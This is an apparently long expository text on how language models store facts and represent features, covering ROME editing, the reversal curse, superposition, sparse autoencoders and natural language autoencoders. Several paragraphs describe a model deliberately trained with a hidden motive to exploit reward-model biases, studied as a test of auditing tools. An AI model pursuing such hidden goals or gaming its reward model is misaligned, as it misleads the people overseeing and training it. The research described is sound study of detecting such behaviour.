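The vector $x$ is the stream at one token. Each row $k_i$ of the first weight matrix acts as a key, and row $v_i$ of the second acts as its value. The product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how well the stream matches the key, and the function $f$ suppresses weak matches. Suppose $x$ matches three keys with strengths of 4, 0.5 and −2, and $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. The block then adds $4v_1 + 0.5v_2$ to the stream. If $v_1$ points towards "Seattle", the stream moves in that direction.

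To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues took 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and collected the pieces of text that best matched each one. Human readers found a pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the texts tended to share their last words, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The values in the upper layers also favoured words that followed the matching texts, but only in a small percentage of cases.

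This describes the arithmetic well, but it doesn't mean each fact has its own pair. GPT-2 small has 3,072 pairs in each of its 12 layers, each with 1,536 weights. At 2 bits per weight, a pair has room for the attributes of about 64 of the invented people. A model that fills its capacity must therefore use each pair for many facts, and each fact probably involves many pairs. (The next section explains how a vector can carry so many things at once.) Many newer models also use a gated MLP, in which a second matrix scales each match up or down. Allen-Zhu and Li found that gating reduced the capacity for facts with only 100 mentions by a factor of about 1.3.

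At this point the fact about Seattle is at "Needle", and the model needs it at "downtown", where it is about to predict the next token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this step in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers and checking when the answer got worse. They found that the early MLPs first add many attributes to the stream at the subject's last token, which for a tower might include its city, country and height. Next, information about the relation, here "is in downtown", reaches the prompt's last token. Finally, attention heads at that token copy over the attribute that fits the relation.

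They also found that these heads often store subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, much as one of the heads Lv and colleagues studied could map some countries to their capitals by itself. So the MLPs are not the only place where facts are stored. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP from their models, which still stored about 2 bits per remaining weight when each fact was mentioned 1,000 times in training. Their capacity fell by a factor of more than 1.5 when each fact was mentioned only 100 times. Models seem to store facts most easily in MLPs, but attention layers can take over that role if training lasts long enough.

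A model needs a separate pass through the network for each token of an answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that when a fact spans several tokens, the model's predictions of the later tokens settle in earlier layers than its prediction of the first. This makes sense because once the model has produced "San" in an answer such as "San Francisco", it has little left to look up.

### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

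Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find which layers matter for recalling a given fact. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with a damaged copy of the same prompt. They add random noise to the embedding vectors of the subject, here "The Space Needle", and the model usually stops predicting the right answer. They then keep the noise but restore one activation from a clean run. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information the model needs to produce the answer.

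Meng and colleagues did this for about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Restoring activations in late layers near the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the answer has nearly formed by then. Restoring them in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also helped, and there the MLPs contributed much more than attention did. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject when they process its last token.

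They then tested this by rewriting a fact in one of those MLPs. Their method, ROME (for Rank-One Model Editing), treats the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they first record the key $k_*$ that the matrix receives at the end of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several contexts. Next, they search for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Rome". They then change the matrix to

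$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

Multiplying this by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$, so the new fact is stored. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. The matrix $C$ describes which directions keys usually take in ordinary text, and using its inverse makes the edit smaller along those directions, so most other facts stay nearly the same. The edited model also mostly gave the new answer to reworded questions, which suggests the edit changed more than its response to one sentence.

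*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layers where causal tracing shows the strongest effect for a fact are not reliably the best ones to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was close to zero, and edits often worked as well or better in layers where tracing had not found a strong effect. Knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did. ROME's success is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that causal tracing had found where facts are stored.

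This is a serious objection to using tracing as a guide for editing, and it weakens the support that ROME seemed to give to the storage claim. A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit can insert "Rome" at one of many layers, including layers that had nothing to do with "Paris". A successful edit therefore shows only that a layer can supply a fact, not that it did so before the edit. The wider account of the lookup is still fairly well supported, because the experiments with blocked attention don't depend on editing. But those experiments show stages spread over many layers, so we shouldn't expect to find the Eiffel Tower's location in any single layer.

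### Two lookups in a row

Some questions, such as the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, need a fact that the prompt doesn't mention. The swap of Texas for California showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step, though a model could have stored "Austin" directly under "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues found this step by drawing what they call an attribution graph.

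To draw one, they first train a substitute for the model's MLPs out of 30 million features, each active only on certain kinds of input. They run the prompt through the substitute and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then prune the weak connections and group similar features by hand. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas feed features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed another group that makes the model more likely to name some capital, and this group and the Texas features together push the model towards "Austin". Another path runs directly from Dallas to "Austin", so the model uses the shortcut and the two steps at the same time.

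The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the original by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely intact, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital. They could also insert features for places that are not American states, but some of these had to be made stronger before the answer changed, perhaps because the second step normally receives a state.

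Looking up facts in two steps saves space. Suppose there are 50 states with 20 cities each, and the model already stores the 1,000 links from cities to states. Linking each city directly to its state capital would take another 1,000 links, while linking each state to its capital takes only 50. But the second lookup has to happen in a later layer than the first, and each layer runs only once per token. A direct link from a well-known city like Dallas to its state capital may exist just because the two appeared together often enough in the training text for the model to store it.

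### Where the comparison with a database breaks down

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often recall a fact more easily in one direction than in the other. When they asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it answered 79% of the questions correctly. When they gave it the parent (Mary Lee Pfeiffer, in Cruise's case) and asked for the famous child, it answered 33% correctly. A database with one row for each parent and child can find either one from the other equally easily.

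A celebrity's name appears far more often than his mother's, so researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. If every training sentence put the name first, the model could complete the sentences but couldn't answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name. The key-value account makes this less surprising. Training on the sentence teaches the model to produce the title when the stream matches Uriah Hawthorne, but doesn't require it to form a key for *Abyssal Melodies* with his name as the value. When the sentence is in the prompt, the same models handle the reversal easily, because attention can find both names there.

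The curse still seems to hold for a model that learns a fact in one direction only and predicts from left to right, but it is not a limit on neural networks in general. Allen-Zhu and Li mention findings that rewriting the training text makes reversed questions easier. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this largely removed the problem in their tests. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, and it beat GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem. Large commercial models are also trained on many facts in both directions, so users will mostly run into the problem with obscure facts. Asking a current model about Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a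 useful test because the example has become famous.

Unlike changing a fact in a database, editing one in a model's weights doesn't reliably leave other facts intact or update the answers that depend on it. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether edited models also changed what follows from an edit. For instance, if an edit gives a person a new father, the model should also give that person new siblings. The editing methods often failed, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Repeated edits also do damage. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied ROME and a related method repeatedly to the same model. It slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, and then broke down abruptly.

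Ordinary training on a new fact can leave a model still confirming the old one when asked about it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models with between 3 and 14 billion weights, for instance that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a certain disease. They then rewrote all the training sentences with a different cure and trained the models again. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new one and almost never the old one. But when asked whether the old one was the cure, they still answered yes, as they did for the new one. The new sentences never stated that the old cure was wrong, just as news reports usually don't state that an older fact is wrong.

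So a model can give one answer when stating a fact and another when judging it. Davidson and colleagues found that models also learn and lose the two abilities at different times. All the models learned to judge the invented facts before they could state them, and the training loss did not show when this happened. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to state the old ones but kept more of the ability to judge them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on real facts. They could often judge but not state facts with middling coverage, such as older basketball scores. Their ability to state facts caught up with their ability to judge them on widely reported facts, but never did on lottery numbers.

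This may be partly because judging an answer takes fewer bits than producing one. Suppose a model has stored only 3 of the 8 bits that identify someone's employer, enough to narrow 263 companies down to 33. If it has to name the employer, it will be right 3% of the time. But it can judge a suggested employer by accepting any of the 33 and rejecting the rest, and it will then accept every true suggestion and reject about seven out of eight false ones.

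The network may also use different parts to recall a fact and to check a stated one. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found two sets of attention heads that check directly whether the colour fits the banana. When the prompt contains "yellow", "concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" and pass on a signal that the statement is plausible. When it contains "red", "discordance heads" do the same but signal that the statement is implausible. The researchers had expected the model to look up the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it does.

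To test this, Kamath and colleagues replaced the yellow feature with a red one, but only in the part of the computation that determines what these heads attend to. The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without first computing the answer. The researchers call their conclusion preliminary, and it is based on a couple of examples in one model.

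*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in four small open models. These models check a sum in their middle layers, mainly by comparing whether the numbers in the text agree, but compute its result only in higher layers. A model therefore checks "5 + 8 = 16" before it has worked out that 5 + 8 makes 13. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models became much better at spotting errors. Nobody has yet run that experiment on stored facts such as birth dates or capitals, where the evidence for a gap between stating a fact and judging it still comes mostly from the models' answers.

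## How activation vectors encode more concepts than they have dimensions

A fact in the weights can affect the next word only through the residual stream. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the residual stream at "Needle" is a single vector that has to hold everything the model has retrieved about the tower, along with the language of the text, the grammar of the sentence and anything else that might help predict the next word. In Gemma-3-4B-it, that vector has only 2,560 numbers. Anthropic researchers have found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the number of dimensions in any known model's residual stream.

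### Features as directions

Researchers look for concepts in directions, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers in a vector. Nothing about the residual stream favours giving each number its own meaning, such as having the seventh number measure how French the text is. If you rotated every vector in the stream in the same way and built the reverse rotation into the weights that read it, the model would give the same answers even though every number had changed.

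The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature is a direction in activation space, and that the feature's strength is the length of the activation along that direction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation vector for the text $x$, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ is its strength. If the model encodes only that a text is in French and mentions a dog, the vector is roughly the French direction plus the dog direction.

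A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the stream with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the results. Layers already do this whenever they multiply by a matrix. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give this as one of their reasons to expect linear features. A neuron can pick up a linear feature in one step, whereas extracting a feature stored nonlinearly would take several layers. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text, because the hypothesis only requires the step from features to vector to be linear.

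The oldest evidence comes from word embeddings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", though researchers have since disputed how much this proves. Probes provide more evidence. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" that let a simple linear probe tell true statements from false ones on many topics.

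Editing the activations is a harder test. Beckmann and Queloz report that after Anthropic researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's produced the answer "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". The feature also reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to cases where a linear probe is accurate, yet pushing the activations along the same direction doesn't reliably change what the model does.

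A stricter version of the hypothesis, due to Park, Choe and Veitch, requires directions to be selective. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the condition as

$$\Pr(z \mid \ell + \alpha \bar{\ell}_m) = \Pr(z \mid \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's vector for the context, $\bar{\ell}_m$ is the direction for one concept, $\alpha$ is how far we move along it, and $z$ is a different concept that can vary independently. Adding the French direction should make "roi" more likely relative to "king", but it shouldn't make kings more likely relative to queens.

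A model's next-token probabilities don't determine the angles between its directions. If one stretches the space of context vectors and makes the opposite change to the unembedding matrix, the angles change but every probability stays the same. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

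### Three features in a plane

If two directions are at right angles, reading one picks up nothing from the other. But a space with 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions that are all at right angles to each other. A model that encodes more features than that, which is called superposition, must let their directions overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a bit of interference from the others.

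The smallest useful case has three features in two dimensions, like three arrows of length 1 pointing from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. The arrows are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5, while the dot product of each with itself is 1.

Suppose only the 12 o'clock feature is active, with strength 1. Its reading is 1, but the readings for the other two features are each −0.5, although their true strength is 0. A function called ReLU changes negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the readings become 1, 0 and 0, which match the true strengths.

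Suppose the features at 12 and 4 o'clock are both active. Each contributes 1 to its own reading and −0.5 to the other's, so each reads as 0.5. The third feature reads −1, which the ReLU clips to 0. A neuron that reads only the 12 o'clock feature gets the same input as if that feature were active alone at half strength. If all three features are active, the arrows cancel to zero, and later layers can't recover which features were active.

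Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how often features occur together. Let each feature be present independently with probability $p$, and measure the squared error of the three readings. Two features are present with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, which costs 0.25 for each of them. All three are present with probability $p^3$, which costs 3. The average error is therefore

$$0.5 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5\,p^2(1+p)$$

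The alternative is to keep two features at right angles, leave out the third and always guess $p$ for its value, which gives an average error of $p(1-p)$. If each feature is present half the time, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. If each is present 1% of the time, sharing has an error about 65 times smaller. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 1/3, and hardly any concept appears in as much as a third of all text.

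Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements by itself. They gave a small network five features of varying importance and had it squeeze them through two dimensions and recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature's direction is its column of $W$, and the bias $b$ can lower a reading so that the ReLU removes small positive errors as well. When features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When features were absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

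Similar networks don't keep every feature either. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which treats all features as equally important, describes a stage at which directions overlap but the network still leaves some features out. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that the lengths of the directions cluster around 1 and 0, so most features have either a full-length direction or effectively none.

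Real streams have far more than two dimensions, and the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two directions picked at random in 2,560 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02, positive or negative, so one active feature barely disturbs the rest. With 100 active features, the disturbances partly cancel and add up to about 0.2. With 2,500, they reach about 1, which is as large as the signal. A model can therefore have a very large number of features as long as only a small fraction of them are active at any one token.

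Superposition may also explain why some neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated things. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons that each stand for one thing seem to be rare in language models, even though the MLP suppresses weak entries one at a time, which might favor such neurons. Their rarity fits the earlier estimate that a single key-value pair must serve many facts. But Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over from toy networks to real ones.

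### Taking the sum apart with sparse autoencoders

If a stream vector is the sum of a few directions from a large unknown collection, researchers might be able to work out the collection from enough examples. They try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that they train on activations saved from one layer of the model.

The encoder first turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, perhaps 40,000 of them for a vector of 2,560. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions, with one direction for each entry in the list:

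$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the directions. Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to lower the loss

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the vector, and the second penalises active entries. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the few largest entries. A list longer than the vector could copy it in endless meaningless ways, so the method depends on using few entries.

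In the clock example, the vector points to 2 o'clock when the features at 12 and 4 o'clock are active. Giving the three arrows strengths of 1, 1 and 0 rebuilds it perfectly, but so does 2, 2 and 1. The first list adds up to 2 and the second to 5, so the penalty favours the first, which is correct. The encoder may still fail to find it, because it has only one multiplication and a ReLU. If it takes dot products with the three arrows, it gets 0.5, 0.5 and, after the ReLU, 0, so the decoder returns a vector of half the right length. Interference can therefore distort the results even if the autoencoder has found all the right directions.

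A person or a language model then has to work out what each entry stands for, usually by looking at the texts where it is most active. Training does not reward directions for being readable, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, but many are readable anyway. For example, Beckmann and Queloz mention a transit infrastructure feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

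Other entries are less tidy. Beckmann and Queloz list several known faults, including features that don't hold up on new data, "splitting" and "absorption". In splitting, a feature for dogs may divide into separate features for breeds. In absorption, the dog feature may stay inactive on poodles because a poodle feature already covers them. Neither is surprising, since one active entry usually adds less to the loss than two. An inactive dog feature therefore doesn't prove that the model has failed to detect a dog.

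Sparse autoencoders fail to find some features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden motive. This version exploited what it treated as known biases of the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text found features for individual biases, such as the chocolate one, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

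Researchers still disagree about how to judge a sparse autoencoder. They can measure how well it rebuilds activations and how few entries it uses, but good scores don't show that the model computes with the directions the autoencoder finds. They can also test the labels given to its features by having a language model use each label to predict where the feature will activate in new text. Joshi and colleagues report that scores on this test can be high even on random structure. This is a serious problem for the method, because a label can predict where a feature activates without capturing anything the model uses.

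Suppressing or amplifying a feature and observing the output, as in the swap of Texas for California, gives better evidence. It supports a claim about what the edit does on the prompts tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, even this doesn't establish what a feature means, and more than one sparse dictionary may reconstruct the same activations well. They see more promise in training on pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If those concepts vary in the right way, the method provably recovers them. But training can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

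Sparse autoencoders can also be judged by whether they help with a practical task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to discover why the chocolate-loving model behaved as it did, and access to a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. For now it seems safest to treat these features as good sources of hypotheses, and to test those hypotheses with interventions.

### Circles, hierarchies and useful overlap

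The arrows on the clock stand for unrelated features that are either present or absent, but the days of the week have an order that wraps around. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Engels and colleagues found weekdays and months arranged in circles inside language models, and that these circles are involved in modular arithmetic, where counting starts again after the last item. For example, moving four sevenths of the way around the circle from Friday leads to Tuesday, four days later. A single direction could not capture this order, because a line from Monday to Sunday puts those two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

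Whether this contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what counts as a feature. Two numbers, a sine and a cosine, give the position on a circle, and a linear probe can read each of them, so the circle can be described as two linear features. But "Tuesday" is not an independent feature with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues had already conceded that a representation can be linear under one choice of features and not under another.

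Hierarchies also have a characteristic geometry. In later work on categories, Park and colleagues found that the members of a category, such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles within "animal", form the corners of a solid. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the direction for "animal" under the causal inner product. This makes sense because learning that an animal is a mammal tells you more about it without making it any more of an animal.

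Prieto and colleagues asked what happens to superposition when features are correlated, as words in real text are. They trained a network like the one Elhage and colleagues used, but the input was a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The network had to squeeze this list into far fewer dimensions and recover it. Its reading for word $i$ is

$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

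The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from all the other words in the passage.

With unrelated features, this sum is noise. But suppose, using invented numbers, that "Christmas" contributes 0.7 to its own reading, "December" and "snow" add 0.3 each, and the bias is −0.3. A passage with all three words correctly gives "Christmas" a reading of 1, and "December" on its own correctly gives it 0. "Christmas" on its own gives a reading of only 0.4, but few passages mention Christmas without any of the words that usually go with it.

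The trained network behaved similarly. When the input contained only the word "Beatles", the network could hardly recover it. In 81% of the test passages that contained the word, the surrounding words improved its recovery. The network arranged the months in a circle, because January appears in passages with December and February more often than with August. Although the months' representations overlapped, a decoder without a ReLU recovered them almost perfectly, because there was little harmful interference for a ReLU to remove.

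This kind of overlap also allows smaller weights, which helps because developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To keep 10,000 words apart and clip the interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. A network that relies on the correlations can have a total close to its number of dimensions, which was 200 in one experiment. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

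Networks trained to add numbers in modular arithmetic also form circles, even though no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the calculation itself, because the network needs sines and cosines to do the sum. When they kept only the directions for those values, the network still got 94% of the answers right, and when they removed those directions, it got 3%. A circle in a plot could therefore reflect either the statistics of the text or a calculation. For weekdays in a large language model, it could well reflect both, and we can't tell by studying a network that sees only lists of words without their order.

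### Turning an activation into English

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a list of numbered entries that somebody must then interpret. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which use a passage of English in place of the list. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation where it would normally receive a token's embedding, and writes a few short snippets about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, consists of only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the text and produces a vector, and training tries to make this vector match the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

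$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to a better match. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, so Anthropic first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

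In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's stream. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a rhyme that fitted the edit. In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian. The texts repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

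In the hidden-motive test, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without the tool.

The texts also contain many false statements. For example, the text generated for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Each autoencoder covers only one layer and generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

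Šekrst and Geld's deeper objection is that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. The text may still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently. His texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the texts did.

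Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information is in their ordinary meaning. This doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection, since an ordinary description of the topic might be enough to find the activation. The rhyme edit is better evidence because it changed what the model wrote. But as Šekrst and Geld argue about a similar experiment, this shows that the state affects the output, not that it is a plan or a belief.

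In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It guessed more accurately when given written descriptions of a handful of its own activations than when given the document itself. The activations evidently held information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

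Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer. This is consistent with reconstruction and good description being different goals. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones during a short final stage of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the texts vague and full of hedges.

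### What gets smaller

Superposition reduces the number of dimensions needed to represent features, which is different from reducing the number of bits. Suppose a model has a million possible features and 50 of them are active at some token. Specifying which 50 takes about 780 bits, and recording the strength of each to 8 bits takes another 400. A residual stream vector in Gemma-3-4B-it has 2,560 numbers, or about 41,000 bits at 16 bits each. That is more than enough bits to describe the active features, but 2,560 dimensions are too few to give each of the million possible features its own.

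A long list can often be recovered exactly from a much shorter one if nearly all of its entries are zero. In the clock example, a single active arrow can be recovered, but the information is lost when all three arrows cancel. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats this encoding as lossy and describes how interference between features grows as more of them share the same dimensions. How much information a real model loses depends on how many features are active together, how they are correlated, and how well the next layer can filter out the interference.

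Sharing dimensions is also different from grouping things under a concept. The directions for "French" and "dentist" may overlap a little because the model has too few dimensions to keep them fully separate, but it can still treat them as entirely different things. Grouping two breeds under "dog" loses the difference between them, no matter how many dimensions the model has.

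## What counts as an internal world model, and the evidence for one

A vector that contains features for dogs, French and the Golden Gate Bridge does not amount to a model of the world. To continue a chess game from a list of moves, for example, a system has to work out where each piece stands and use that to find a legal move, and a feature for chess is not enough to do this. Researchers disagree about whether language models do anything similar, partly because they use the term "world model" for different things. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and they propose a definition that researchers can test.

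### A floor plan inside a robot vacuum

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a neural network that turns camera images of a living room into commands for the motors. Suppose we suspect that the network's activations contain the robot's position on a simple floor plan. We can measure where the robot is in the real room, or we can take the activations that the camera image produces and read the position off them with a probe. If the two always agree, the activations contain a model of the room:

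$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

Here $w$ is the actual state of the room, $\varphi$ converts it into a position on the floor plan, $\alpha$ is the camera, $f_1$ is the first part of the network, and $g$ is the probe. Real networks satisfy this only approximately. The probe has to be simple, and is usually linear, because a complicated enough probe could find the robot in the picture by itself. The conversion $\varphi$ has to be simple too, which in practice usually means a person can understand it.

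The rest of the network might still ignore the position that the probe finds. The network uses the floor plan if the position on it is enough to predict some aspect of what the robot does, such as which way it turns:

$$h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$$

In this equation, $z$ is the activations and $f_2$ is the rest of the network. The function $h$ extracts the turn from the motor commands, and $\varphi_2$ gives the turn for each position. When the equation holds, the computation factors through the floor plan, so we can predict the turn from the position alone. Researchers test this by editing the position in the activations and checking whether the robot turns as it would at the new position.

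Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a causal world model, and it may explain only part of the output. They cite a 2017 network, trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was positive. Setting that neuron to one made the network write positive text, and setting it to zero made it write negative text, although the neuron alone did not determine the next character.

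Two more conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. If the robot also received its coordinates by radio, we could find them in its activations without learning anything about the network. This condition is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose a network receives a rolling ball's positions at successive moments, and a linear probe finds the ball's velocity in the activations. The velocity is the latest position minus the previous one, divided by the time between them, so it was already a linear function of the input.

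A world model counts as "emergent" only if the function that reads it from the network's internal layers is simpler than any function that could read it from the output. If developers had trained the robot's network to report the robot's position, finding that position one layer earlier would be unsurprising.

The definition concerns what is inside a network, so perfect behaviour doesn't prove that the network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table of move sequences, like the earlier table of sums, could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe without containing a model of the game. They also leave the effects of actions for later work, so a network can meet their definition by representing how things are, even if it doesn't represent how they change. This is only part of what people usually mean by a world model. In general-purpose language models,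 they expect researchers to find at most "local" world models, which work on some inputs and play no role on others.

### Correspondence, use and control tasks

Philosophers who study mental representation have arrived at similar conditions. In *Exploitable Isomorphism and Structural Representation*, Nicholas Shea (2014) argues that an internal structure represents something by resembling it only if relations among the internal states match relations among the things they stand for (structural correspondence) and the system uses that match (exploitation). For instance, each place cell in a rat's brain fires when the rat is in a particular spot in a maze. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to fire together, so the relations between cells match the layout of the maze. The rat would exploit this match if it used the links between cells to plan a route, but not if it only linked each cell to a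 fixed response, such as turning left.

This requirement is stricter than the one for the vacuum cleaner, which could react correctly to every position without using the fact that two positions are next to each other. *Can Structural Correspondences Ground Real World Representational Content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2026) applies the two conditions to language models. Williams argues that correspondences alone are not enough, and that exploitation is harder to establish for a system that deals only in text. A model that correctly completes a sentence about Paris has succeeded at producing words, so it takes further argument to show that its success depends on facts about the city.

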